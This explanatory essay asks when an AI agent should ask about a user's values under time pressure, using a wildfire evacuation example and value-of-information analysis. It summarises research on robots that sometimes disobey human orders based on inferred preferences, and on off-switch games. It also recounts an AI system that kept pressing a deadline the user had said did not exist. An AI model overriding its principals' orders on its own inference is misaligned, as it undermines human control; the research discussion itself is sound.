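# Whether AI agents should ask about a user's values before acting under time pressure

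## What does it mean to ask about someone's values when time is short?

AI agents are software systems that carry out a task over many steps, and people increasingly let them give advice or act on their behalf. Some of that work involves a value trade-off, a choice between two things a person cares about, such as survival and independence or safety and privacy, where serving one harms the other. An agent that does not know which matters more to the person can ask, but in an emergency, waiting for an answer may do more damage than a wrong guess. Guessing saves time, but the agent may make a trade-off the person would never have chosen.

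A wildfire is approaching a family's home. An agent on the family's phone has access to the county's alerts, the fire map and the traffic. The family has two horses, and loading them into the trailer takes about ten minutes. The agent has to advise the family either to leave at once or to load the horses first. This family is invented, but the choice is common. *Animal Evacuation During a Wildfire*, from the Northern California public broadcaster KQED, describes many evacuees having to decide whether to bring their animals, and some who lack the time or the means. NIST, the US government's standards institute, warns that wildfires now leave communities "minutes, not hours" to escape. Its *ESCAPE Factsheet* lists stopping to help other residents or to collect belongings among the reasons that fire traps people.

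### Values, facts and permissions

"Would you accept some extra danger to save the horses?" is a question about values because the answer depends on how a person ranks the things they care about. An agent can't get the answer from a map or sensor, and two families facing the same fire with the same kind of trailer can answer differently without either being mistaken.

A factual question is about the state of the world, such as whether the trailer is already hitched, whether the horses load calmly when there is smoke, or whether the south road is open. The family may know the answer, but someone else may too, and the agent can often look it up without interrupting anyone.

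When an agent requests permission, it asks someone to authorise a particular action, such as giving the gate code to a neighbour with a second trailer. The agent may know exactly how much the horses matter to the family and still not be entitled to give out the code.

This household could need all three within a few minutes, and everyday wording doesn't separate them. If the agent asks "Do you want to take the horses?" and the father says no, he might mean that the horses are not worth the risk, that he thinks there is no time (a belief about the fire that could be wrong), or that his sister fetched them this morning. The agent would learn what to do next but not much about what the family values. Whether a family would accept "some extra danger" also depends on how much, so to get a useful ranking, the agent has to include its estimate of the danger in the question.

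Sometimes facts or rules remove the need to ask about values. California's standard evacuation wording, set out in Cal Alerts' *Evacuation Guidelines*, says that people with pets and livestock should leave when a warning is issued, without waiting for an order. An order means there is an immediate threat to life. It is a lawful instruction to leave, and it closes the area to the public. *Evacuation Warnings vs. Evacuation Orders*, from the state's emergency office, Cal OES, likewise tells anyone who needs extra time to leave at the warning. A family that follows this advice doesn't have to choose between their horses and their own safety, because they load the horses while there is still time. Their priorities matter when the warning came late or they missed it, and taking another ten minutes is now a real risk. Once an order is out, an agent that started a discussion of priorities would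 be working against the official instruction to leave.

### Four options

The agent can ask about the family's values and hold back its advice until somebody replies. If the reply comes in time, the advice will fit the family.

An agent can act without asking by guessing what the person prefers. The guess rests on a prior, which is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to the person's possible preferences before asking. In a fire, perhaps most families would put getting out first, so the agent advises leaving. Evidence about a particular family can change those probabilities a lot. For example, people who turned back for their horses in the last fire are probably not typical.

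An agent can ask about a user's values while taking a provisional action, meaning a step that keeps the main options open until the user answers. An agent helping a family evacuate might say, "Get the children into the truck and hitch the trailer. While you do that, tell me how much risk you would take for the horses." Provisional actions usually have some downside, and here the family loses a little time if they hitch the trailer and then decide to leave without the horses.

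The agent can also give advice that covers each likely preference: "If getting everyone out matters most, drive now. If you would take a real risk to save the horses, you have at most ten minutes, and you must use the south road." The family can then choose without telling the agent its priorities. This works well when there are only two or three likely preferences and the person is the one who will act. It works badly when a frightened person has to take in a long message. It fails when the agent itself must act, because if the decision to close a valve depends on the user's preference, the agent has to know that preference first.

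Any plan to ask also needs a default, which is what the agent does if no answer comes in time. Without one, a family too busy to look at the phone gets no advice. Reversibility, or how fully and easily someone can undo a choice, is one reason to prefer one default over another. If the family leaves the horses, they may still be rescued, because KQED reports that volunteers of the Napa Community Animal Response Team travel behind evacuation lines to rescue animals. Staying too long can kill the whole family. Horses left behind may still die, which is also irreversible, so reversibility alone does not settle the matter. But it does make "leave now" the more defensible default when the agent has little idea what the family would say.

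### How urgent is it?

Urgency is a comparison between the time available and the time needed. Cova, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Simulating Dire Wildfire Scenarios*, turn it into a score for whole communities:

direness = (time needed to evacuate ÷ time until the fire arrives) − 1

A score above zero means the evacuation will not finish before the fire arrives, and the scenario is classed as dire. In the worked example, a fire is two miles away at 1:00 p.m. and moving at one mile an hour. Officials have two hours to evacuate residents and need one and a half, which gives a score of −0.25. At 1:30, a tailwind triples the fire's speed, cutting the time left from an hour and a half to half an hour. Residents still need an hour, so the score rises to 1.0.

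The same calculation works for one household, but urgency then depends partly on what the family wants to save. Suppose they need 20 minutes to drive to safety and the fire will block the road in 40, which gives a score of −0.5. Loading the horses raises the time needed to 30 minutes and the score to −0.25. Asking the family about their priorities also uses up time, say two minutes. If the wind triples the fire's speed, the road will be blocked in about 13 minutes, and the family can't drive to safety in time even without the horses. There is then no point in asking whether to save them, and the agent should look for a place to shelter.

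Delay can do different amounts of harm in two situations with the same number of minutes left. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, and Adam Seiver, a critical-care specialist at Stanford, distinguish three cases in their work on trauma care, *Time-Critical Action* (1997). In the first, the loss grows with every moment of delay, as when a patient is bleeding into the abdomen. In the second, there is a deadline, before which delay does little or no harm and after which it does a great deal. If a road closes at a known minute, for example, a question that fits comfortably before then does almost no harm. In the third, the deadline is uncertain, and the decision maker has only probabilities for when it falls. The wildfire family most likely faces an uncertain deadline, which in practice behaves more like a growing loss because each extra minute adds some chance that the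 road has already closed.

The delay cost is the expected loss from waiting for an answer instead of acting now. Horvitz and Seiver compute a similar quantity, the expected value of the best action now minus the expected value of the best action later, and point out that it depends on what happens in the meantime. Provisional action is useful because it can reduce this loss. For example, a bleeding patient who is receiving fluids may lose less from a ten-minute delay than one who is receiving nothing.

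An earlier medical program shows how much the rate of loss matters. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, describe Protos, which weighed the benefit of further computation against the harm of delaying treatment. They modelled the value of treatment as falling either linearly or exponentially with delay, and measured the loss in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. In one case of a possibly life-threatening breathing problem, Protos stopped computing after 20 seconds and recommended an action. When the researchers changed only the loss per second, reducing it, Protos computed for 40 seconds. Protos used the time to work on a factual matter, the probability of a disease, and did not ask the patient anything, but waiting for a reply would harm the patient as much as computing for the same length of time.

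Some pressure is only felt or claimed. In O'Reilly's *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship, So I Asked It Why*, a developer recounts telling an AI system that a software release had no deadline, but the system kept behaving as though it had one. People can also feel less pressure than they are under. Cova and colleagues recount that Paradise, California, had lived through 13 near misses in two decades before the 2018 Camp Fire destroyed much of the town. Officials were planning for an evacuation of two to three hours when homes on the town's north edge were less than 90 minutes from igniting.

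Claimed urgency is harder to handle, because someone may have invented it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, cautions that Claude cannot always verify claims and may be the target of deception meant to trigger a harmful intervention. The passage concerns an AI system deciding whether to intervene on its own initiative. A false deadline would be an easy way to trigger such an intervention, since it makes the system think there is no time to check. So an agent that is about to skip a question about values for lack of time has good reason to first take a few seconds to ask what makes the situation urgent and whether anything can confirm it.

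### From calendar software to AI agents

The choice between asking and acting is older than language models. Horvitz and Barry (1995) argued in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* that whether more information is worth the time depends on how fast outcomes get worse. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied similar reasoning to software in which either the user or the program can take the initiative. The paper's twelve principles include considering what the user might want and how sure the software can be of it, using dialogue to settle the uncertainties that matter, weighing the burden of bothering people needlessly, and limiting the harm from poor guesses.

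Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that scanned the email a person had just opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar without asking. Each option had one value if the user wanted the service and another if they did not. LookOut weighted these values by the probability of each case to get the option's expected value, then chose the option with the highest expected value. The numbers below are made up to illustrate the calculation.

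| Option | User wants the appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing when the probability that the user wants help is below about 29%, act when it is above about 86%, and ask in between. Horvitz notes that failing to provide a wanted service is worse for a rushed user, which lowers the probability needed for acting. It seems reasonable to assume that being asked also bothers a rushed user more. If the value of doing nothing when the user wants help falls to 0.2, and the value of asking drops by 0.2 in both columns, the range in which asking is best shrinks to between 44% and 57%, so the agent should ask only when it is much closer to undecided.

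Two of LookOut's behaviors are early versions of the options above. When it could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week, following a principle of "doing less" but doing it correctly, which is close to a provisional action. When nobody replied to its question, its default was to make an apologetic gesture and disappear, which is fine for a calendar assistant but would be terrible in a fire. LookOut's question was also easy to answer, because "Shall I create this appointment?" is close to a permission request. It concerns an immediate intention and does not ask anyone to rank things they care about.

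Recent research on AI agents has kept this framework. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) weighs how much a mid-task question reduces uncertainty against the interruption and delay it causes. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), which cites Horvitz, models agents that can search existing records, ask a person, or continue with work that does not depend on the answer. Searching matters for questions about values too, because someone's emails or notes may already record a preference. Most of the paper's examples, though, concern missing task details, such as which time zone defines a business day.

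Companies that build agents give them general guidance on when to ask. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when there is genuine ambiguity and to respect a user's right to make decisions about their own life, but it also counts unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks as a failing. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, stresses that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well in cases their instructions don't cover. This leans towards improving what a model can infer before it asks, while Anthropic's wording leaves more room for asking. A family with a fire approaching needs more specific guidance on how many minutes an answer is worth. How often current models ask is a separate empirical question.

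### Three settings

Emergency medical advice, support for someone in a suicidal crisis, and autonomous operations all raise this problem in different forms. In a medical emergency, the patient may be unconscious or confused, so a bystander or a surrogate (someone who decides for a person who cannot) may have to answer instead. Calling an ambulance is easy to reverse, but harm can grow by the minute and some of it is permanent, such as the loss of brain tissue in a stroke.

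A person in a suicidal crisis is usually present and able to type, but the crisis may be distorting the preferences an agent would ask about. Danger can stay level for hours and then rise within minutes, so the agent may not be able to assume that each minute of delay adds the same risk. Death is irreversible, but sending the police to someone's door against their wishes can also do lasting damage to their privacy and their willingness to seek help again.

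In autonomous operations, where an agent runs servers, purchases or machinery with little supervision, the person with the authority to answer may be asleep or busy with other agents. Wang and colleagues model this with a human who is available only some of the time and can answer one question per period. Waiting can cost anything from nothing to very large sums a minute, depending on what has gone wrong. Operators can often restore a server from a backup, but they may be unable to recover a payment or a deleted file that nobody copied.

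## When is an answer worth the delay?

A factory manager who can test a sample of parts before accepting a delivery faces much the same choice as the agent on the family's phone. The test costs money and may not change the decision. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) shows how to calculate the value of such a test before running it. The same method works for a question the agent might ask a family during a fire, provided the agent can assign rough probabilities to what it doesn't know.

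### Pricing an answer in advance

Suppose first that the agent can't ask. It compares its options as LookOut did, using its prior to calculate the expected value of each, which Raiffa and Schlaifer call expected utility. The highest expected value is the value of acting now.

If the agent can ask, it considers each possible reply. Each reply would change the agent's probabilities, and so might change which action is best. The agent calculates the expected utility of the best action after each reply, then averages the results, weighting each by the probability of that reply.

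V(now) = max over actions of E[utility]

V(after) = average over replies of (max over actions of E[utility, given the reply])

value of information = V(after) − V(now)

An agent that acts now has to choose one action for every kind of family, but if it waits for a reply, it can fit the action to what it hears. Apart from the delay, hearing the reply never lowers the expected value of the agent's choice, because the agent could always ignore the reply and do what it would have done anyway.

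Raiffa and Schlaifer then subtract the cost of the test. For an agent under time pressure, most of that cost is delay:

net value of asking = value of information − expected delay cost

The agent should ask when the net value of asking is above zero. The penalty for delay grows with the wait, most simply by a fixed amount per minute. Wang and colleagues similarly give each unfinished task a fixed penalty per period. They add one penalty for interrupting a person and another for the person's effort in answering, so the interruption penalty applies even if the agent withdraws the question before the person answers.

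The subtraction only makes sense if both terms are in the same unit. In one of Raiffa and Schlaifer's examples, a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug can measure both terms in patients cured, among future patients and among those in the trial. For the family, the unit has to be something like how bad they themselves would judge each outcome to be. The subtraction also assumes that waiting hurts every option equally. In a fire it often doesn't, because a five-minute wait can leave too little time to load the horses but enough for the family to drive away. The agent then has to compute V(after) from the options that will still be available when the reply arrives.

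The Stanford engineer Ronald Howard described the same quantity by imagining a clairvoyant who reveals an unknown number for a fee. In his 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), he treats the fee as a ceiling on the value of any real investigation, since none can be worth more than perfect knowledge. Raiffa and Schlaifer derive the same ceiling from the loss the decision maker expects from acting now, which exactly equals the value of perfect knowledge. An agent can use this ceiling as a quick check before analyzing a particular question.

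### Two kinds of family

Suppose the agent thinks the family is one of two kinds. A horses-first family would accept the extra danger of staying to load the horses, and a people-first family would not. The agent assigns probability p to the family being horses-first and 1 − p to its being people-first. It has to advise either leaving now or loading the horses first. A family loses nothing if the advice suits it, and the table shows what it loses otherwise.

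| Advice | Loss to a horses-first family | Loss to a people-first family | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now | L1 | 0 | pL1 |
| Load first | 0 | L2 | (1 − p)L2 |

Without asking, the agent picks the advice with the smaller expected loss. A perfect answer would remove that loss entirely, because the agent would then always give the right advice. So a perfect answer is worth

min(pL1, (1 − p)L2)

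The numbers in this example are invented. This family turned back for its horses in the last fire, so the agent sets p, the probability that the family puts its horses first, at 0.7. It sets L1, the loss if a horses-first family leaves its animals behind, at 10, and L2, the loss if a people-first family stays in danger to load them, at 40. Leaving now has an expected loss of 0.7 × 10 = 7, and loading first has an expected loss of 0.3 × 40 = 12. The agent's best advice is therefore to leave, even though the family would probably prefer to load. A perfect answer is worth 7 because it would eliminate the expected loss from leaving now.

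A frightened person may misread the question or tap the wrong button. If each kind of family gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, there is a 3% chance that the family is people-first but says "load", a loss of 40, and a 7% chance that it is horses-first but says "leave", a loss of 10. The expected loss from these errors is 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9, which reduces the answer's value from 7 to 5.1. In general, an error rate of e reduces the value by e × (pL1 + (1 − p)L2). Here the value reaches zero when about 37% of answers are wrong, and above that rate the agent should advise leaving whatever the family says.

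There may also be no reply. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone answers after one minute. If nobody does, the agent waits until five minutes have passed and then gives its default advice, "leave now". It would have given the same advice without asking, so the question gains nothing when nobody replies, and its expected value is 0.6 × 5.1 = 3.06. The expected wait is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 minutes.

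| | Slow fire (0.5 per minute) | Fast fire (2 per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of asking | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| Expected delay cost | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Net value | +1.76 | −2.14 |
| Decision | Ask | Advise leaving now |

The decision about whether to ask changes when each minute of delay reduces the value of the outcome by about 1.18. Even a perfect answer is worth only 7, and this upper limit would have settled some cases sooner. For example, if each minute of delay reduces the value by 2, no question that takes longer than three and a half minutes can be worth asking.

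Most of the expected delay comes from waiting for replies that never come. If all replies arrive within a minute, the agent can stop waiting then. In the fast fire, asking would then lose 2 through delay and gain 3.06 from the possible answer, so the agent should ask in both fires. Real replies arrive at different times, so a one-minute limit would miss some of them, but with a long limit the delay can do more harm than the answer to a good question is worth.

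A fixed rate per minute also understates the loss from slow questions. Suppose the loss from the first minute is still 0.5, but the total grows with the square of the time, as it might when a fire is approaching a road. A one-minute wait then means a loss of 0.5 and a five-minute wait a loss of 12.5, for an expected loss of 5.3. The agent should then give its advice at once, even in a fire that looked slow. Applying the same formula to the average wait of 2.6 minutes would give only about 3.4, because averaging the waits first understates the loss from the long ones.

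An agent can also learn what the family wants by acting and letting them correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of doing this with the value of asking a question. If the agent says "leave now" and half of all horses-first families would immediately object, the expected loss from not asking falls from 7 to 3.5, which is then the most a question can save. Relying on correction works for spoken advice, which a father can reject in a second, but not for an action that nobody can take back.

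### High stakes are not enough

Even when lives are at risk, a question is worth asking only if the answer might change the action. The formula has no separate term for how serious the situation is, so the size of the losses matters only when there is such a chance. If the flames are so close that even a horses-first family would want to leave, both kinds of family need the same advice, and the answer is worth nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general condition: a question has no positive information value if the reply does not change the agent's beliefs, what it has authority to do, or the value of its actions.

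Higher stakes can make a question worthless. Suppose L2 rises from 40 to 4,000, as if staying to load would very probably kill someone. A perfect answer is still worth 7, because the agent's default is to leave and its only possible mistake is abandoning horses the family wanted to save. But if 10% of answers are wrong, acting on "load" would add an expected loss of 0.03 × 4,000 = 120 from people-first families who answered wrongly, while avoiding a loss of only 6.3 among horses-first families who answered correctly. The agent would therefore advise leaving after either reply, so it has no reason to ask.

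If an answer can change the action, it is worth more when the stakes are higher. Doubling both losses doubles its value. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, used language models to estimate these quantities and tested the effect of stakes in a guessing game. A correct guess earned 1 point when the target was an animal and 10 when it was a patient's disease, and each question took 0.05 points off the score in both cases. In the example they report, the agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a rule based only on confidence would have stopped it. The questions were factual, but the same reasoning applies to questions about values.

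Howard's main example shows that the size of an uncertainty can be a poor guide to the value of removing it. A company is bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. The range of possible rival bids is twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the costs. Howard explains that the company can do more with the rival bid. Once it knows that bid, it can decide whether to win the contract, whereas knowing its costs only helps it avoid contracts that would lose money.

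In the same example, knowing both numbers is worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values (29 units against 28). The effect can be much larger in a fire. Learning whether the family would take a risk for the horses won't change the agent's advice if it believes the south road is closed, and learning the state of the road won't change it if the agent is going to advise leaving the horses anyway. Each piece of information may be worth nothing alone, but the two together could change the advice. An agent that values its questions one at a time will miss this. It should usually check the road first, then decide whether asking about the family's values has become worthwhile.

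### Guessing at the thing to be learned

The calculation looks circular. The agent needs L1 and L2 to decide whether to ask how the family ranks its horses against its safety, but those numbers already reflect how families rank the two.

However, the agent only needs to know what the possible rankings are and roughly how likely each one is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation with a robot that is trying to serve a human whose preferences it doesn't fully know. The robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to stop it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the setup as a draw by Nature, in which the human sees how much the action is worth and the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

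Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting beats the robot's best alternative by the smaller of the expected gain from cases in which the action is good and the expected loss from cases in which it is bad. This generalizes the two-type formula. If "load first" is the proposed action and "leave now" is switching off, loading is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −40 with probability 0.3, so letting the family decide is worth min(7, 12) = 7. Strictly, the robot is asking for permission, but the reply is valuable because it reveals something about the human's ranking.

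Their paper also explains why designers so often leave this uncertainty out. If an agent can never learn more about what people want, its designer can replace all the possible preferences with their average without changing its behavior. The spread of preferences matters only when someone can answer. For the fire, the average value of loading is 7 − 12 = −5, so without an answer the agent advises everyone to leave.

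Rough guesses at the losses may also be good enough. The table below repeats the wildfire calculation with each loss halved and doubled, keeping the 10% error rate, the 60% chance of a reply and the five-minute limit.

| Losses | Advice without asking | Value of asking | Slow fire (cost 1.3) | Fast fire (cost 5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 = 10, L2 = 40 | Leave | 3.06 | Ask | Act |
| L1 = 10, L2 = 20 | Load | 2.82 | Ask | Act |
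| L1 = 10, L2 = 80 | Leave | 2.34 | Ask | Act |
| L1 = 5, L2 = 40 | Leave | 1.17 | Act | Act |
| L1 = 20, L2 = 40 | Load | 5.64 | Ask | Ask |

Getting L2 wrong by a factor of two in either direction doesn't change whether the agent should ask. This is reassuring, because a faster fire would presumably raise L2 along with the harm from delay. An error in L1 does change the decision, because L1 is the loss when the agent's default, leaving, is wrong, and asking is valuable because it prevents that loss. An agent with only a few seconds to think should therefore use them to estimate how bad its default would be for someone who disagrees with it. This is a little easier because, as Raiffa and Schlaifer point out, only differences are needed, so the agent can ignore everything the family will lose in the fire whatever it does.

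But part of the objection still holds. Setting L1 at 10 and L2 at 40 means comparing losses to two quite different kinds of family, and this family's answer will not show how to weigh one against the other. Someone, probably the agent's designer, has to decide that. In the second row of the table, halving L2 did not change the decision about asking, but it changed the default from leaving to loading. A family that does not see the question in time therefore gets advice that depends on someone else's value judgement.

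### When the prior is wrong

A bad prior is more dangerous than a bad estimate of the losses because it can stop the agent from asking the question that would correct it. Suppose the agent ignores what this family did in the last fire and assumes that only one family in five would take a risk for its horses. With the same losses and 10% wrong answers, it would advise leaving after either reply, so it concludes that the question has no value, even if waiting would cause no loss. Any prior below about 31% has this effect. If the right figure for this family is 70%, the agent gives up a net value of 1.76 in the slow fire by not asking.

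*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a human who gives a robot an order in each round. The robot uses the orders so far to infer what the human cares about, then either follows the latest order or takes the action it estimates the human would actually prefer. If its model of the human is accurate, a robot that sometimes disobeys does at least as well as one that always obeys, and it does better when the human makes mistakes.

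The researchers then gave the robot a wrong list of the things a human might care about. When the list left out things that mattered, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. When the list included irrelevant extras, the robot was more obedient than it needed to be but still outperformed blind obedience. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards including too much. These robots received orders and didn't ask questions, so the result applies to the fire by analogy. An agent whose model of a family covers travel time, property and injury, but leaves out an animal that someone has raised for twenty years, will be sure of its advice because it hasn't considered something that matters to them.

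They also tested a way for the robot to notice the problem. For the first ten rounds, the robot obeys every order and checks how often the action it would infer from that order alone matches the order. With an accurate model, the two should match nearly every time. If they often differ, the robot assumes its list is missing something and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this did better than trusting the faulty model, and it did no worse when the model was right.

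An agent can't ask a family ten rounds of questions during an evacuation. But if it has been on the family's phone for a year, it can check how many of their ordinary choices its model of them would have predicted. If it has often been wrong about what they want, it should put less weight on its confidence now and be readier to ask. When there isn't time to ask, it should follow the official instruction rather than its own guess about what the family wants.

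Making the agent less sure of everything is a poor substitute for this. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots served people best when their uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made the robots more willing to wait for a human but less useful, especially when they had more actions to choose from. In a fast-moving fire, an overly uncertain agent would keep asking questions when it should be telling the family to leave.

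Dong and colleagues' results show some sign of this. They ran their method with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The exceptions came when the penalty for asking was high. In one set of guessing games with Gemini, with a penalty of 0.2 per question, the method scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. Asking only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty should do no worse on average than never asking if the model's probabilities are right, so the model was probably overestimating what it would learn. When the researchers checked those probabilities separately, they found them reasonably accurate for animals and less accurate for diseases. Both games used factual questions. Only the study's flight-choice task was clearly about preferences, and a preference for fewer stops is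 very different from a choice between a horse and a safe road.

The person answering may also be unreliable, to a degree that varies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when little depends on the choice and fewer when a lot does. They also give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. If a robot is certain of what someone wants and that person sometimes chooses badly, handing over the decision can only make things worse. But a robot with a bad prior will be just as certain. So before an agent treats a person's panic as a reason not to ask, it should have better evidence of what they want than its model's confidence.

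### Being owed a say

So far, the reason for asking has been to get better results. Some people will object that the agent should ask even if it is certain that the family would choose to leave. The answer would then have no information value, but the decision would still be about their own family and horses. Philosophers use the term "paternalism" for acting for someone's good without regard to their own choice, and guessing that choice correctly doesn't obviously excuse it.

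One response is to count being asked as a benefit. *Proactive Service Agents* notes that a question with no information value can still affect politeness, commitment or the relationship. The agent could add that benefit to the value of the answer and compare the total with the loss from the delay, as before. In the slow fire, the agent should ask even when it already knows the answer if the family values being consulted at more than 1.3. In the fast fire, that value would have to exceed 5.2.

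That will not satisfy anyone who thinks people have a right to a say, because a right that a few minutes of delay can outweigh is a weak one. Howard himself took the stricter view when lives were at stake. In a 1980 essay that Howard and Matheson also reprint, he argues that no one may impose a large risk on another person without consent, and that only the person at risk, or an agent that person has chosen, may ethically use his methods for weighing deadly risks. On this view, consent must come before the calculation, and no expected benefit can make up for its absence. A family that installs an evacuation assistant has delegated some decisions to it, but has probably never said whether it may risk their lives to save their horses.

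Howard's principle also applies to waiting. An agent that holds back its advice for five minutes while a fire approaches exposes the family to a danger they didn't agree to. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes someone about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, with no time for a warning. Mill thought a bystander could pull the person back without really infringing their liberty, because nobody wants to fall into the river. If the bridge was only risky, he thought the bystander should warn the person and let them decide, unless they were a child, delirious or too agitated to think. For Mill, a shortage of time justifies acting without asking only when it is clear what the person wants. The family's case is closer to the risky bridge, because they might accept some danger for the sake of their horses.

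An agent that only gives advice can leave the decision to the family with almost no delay. It can say, "Leave now. If you're thinking of staying for the horses, the road may close in ten minutes," which is a warning in Mill's sense. An agent that acts by itself, for instance by shutting off the water or sending the only available trailer elsewhere, makes the decision for them, so it needs their agreement or earlier authorization. Medical consent rules draw similar distinctions, with exceptions for emergencies.

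Consulting people can also go wrong. Dong and colleagues point out that users should be free to decline a question, and a mother getting three children into a truck may reasonably prefer an assistant that just tells her what to do. If the agent would advise her to leave no matter what she answers, as in the case where L2 was 4,000, asking for her preference only makes it seem that her answer could change the advice. The agent should tell her what it advises and why, and leave her free to overrule it.

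## Which question tells the agent most in the least time?

Suppose the fire is slow enough for the agent to ask the family something. It could ask how much danger they would accept for the horses, what they would most hate to lose, or where they want to live if the house burns down. Each question takes a few seconds to read, but some answers would improve the agent's advice far more than others. The agent can use the value-of-information formula to compare questions as well as to decide whether to ask at all. Computer scientists were using it this way by 2000 in work on preference elicitation, which means choosing questions to learn what a person prefers.

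### Asking one question at a time

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program that advises pregnant women about prenatal testing. The tests detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but add a risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depends on how bad a woman thinks each outcome would be. Doctors often assumed that all women had the same preferences, and so recommended testing to everyone over 35.

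The program starts from a prior based on the recorded preferences of other women. It then repeats four steps:

1. Find the best plan given the current probabilities.
2. Estimate how much the woman would lose, on average, by following that plan instead of the one her true preferences favor. If the loss is small enough, recommend the plan and stop.
3. Simulate the answers to each possible question, and ask the one with the highest value of information.
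4. Use her answer to update the probabilities, then start again.

Each question is a standard gamble, in which the person chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. A typical medical version offers a pill that will either cure a condition or cause a painless death, with stated odds. Interviewers usually repeat the gamble with different odds until the person's answer changes. Chajewska and colleagues skip most of those repetitions because they prove that the most useful odds to ask about are always ones that make two plans equally good. If loading the horses adds a 1-in-100 danger, the agent should ask whether the family would accept that danger. A family that would accept a danger of 1 in 10,000 could still be right to leave. People answer least reliably near their limit, but a family whose limit is close to 1 in 100 loses little if the agent chooses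 the wrong plan.

The researchers tested the program on preferences that 51 women had given in an earlier study, using most of them to build the prior and the rest to simulate answers. With the looser of two stopping rules, it asked between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, even though the model had 108 possible outcomes. The average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. The stricter rule cut that loss by roughly half or more, but took between 5.9 and 9 questions. The worst single loss under the looser rule was 0.28, which would be a lot to risk when someone's life is at stake.

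### Reducing uncertainty is not the goal

The largest uncertainty isn't always the most valuable one for an agent to ask about, as Howard's bidding example showed. The table below compares three invented questions for the family that is 70% likely to put its horses first, using the same losses of 10 and 40. Uncertainty is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

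| Question | Likely answers | Uncertainty removed | Improvement in advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| If you lose the house, what matters most: the children's school, relatives nearby, privacy or low rent? | Four, equally likely | 2 bits | 0 |
| Would you spend most of your savings to treat a sick horse? | Yes 50%, no 50% | 1 bit | 2.75 |
| Would you accept a 1-in-100 chance of the fire trapping you to save the horses? | Yes 70%, no 30% | 0.88 bits | 7 |

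The housing question teaches the agent the most about the family, but the answer can't change whether the family should leave now. The savings question helps because attachment to the horses affects both choices. The figure assumes that 65% of horses-first families would say yes, against 15% of the others. If the family says yes, the agent is 91% sure that they are horses-first and advises loading; if they say no, it advises leaving. This lowers the expected loss from 7 to 4.25. The last question has the most predictable answer but is the most useful, because it asks about the actual choice.

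*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) compared two approaches to choosing questions in simulations. One asked about the preference with the widest range of possible values and halved that range, which gave the best theoretical guarantees. The other asked only about preferences that affected the current best decision, and it worked much better in practice. *VISTA* (2026), a method for fitting a language model to a user's values from a few survey answers, applies the same idea. It picks questions that help predict the answers that matter later, rather than questions that only tell it more about the user, and it stops when the best remaining question would add little. But a better prediction doesn't always lead to a better action, so an agent in a fire should ask only questions whose answers could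 improve what it does.

### When one answer changes nothing

Chajewska's program looks only one question ahead. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, shows what that can miss. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model of choosing a series of actions when part of the situation, here the person's preferences, is hidden. The program can either keep asking questions, each of which carries a penalty and may get a wrong answer, or make a decision and stop.

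In Boutilier's example, six outcomes form a ring, and the user likes two neighboring ones and dislikes the rest. Without knowing which two, the program can choose any neighboring pair and get one of them at random, or take a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75. If it asks whether the user likes outcome six and the answer is yes, two pairs are still possible, and the better gamble is worth about 0.73, less than the safe outcome. No single answer changes the decision, so a program that looks one step ahead asks nothing. But two or three questions would identify the pair and raise the value to about 0.95. Each question subtracts 0.02, so the program would lose roughly 0.05 by asking and gain 0.20, ignoring the 3% of answers that are wrong.

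Recent work on language models, such as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), also treats these sequences as essential. But starting a sequence is risky under time pressure. If the user stops replying after the first question in Boutilier's example, the program takes the safe outcome anyway and has wasted the time. An agent should work out how many answers it needs before it asks the first question. If there is time for only one question, it should look for one that can change the advice by itself.

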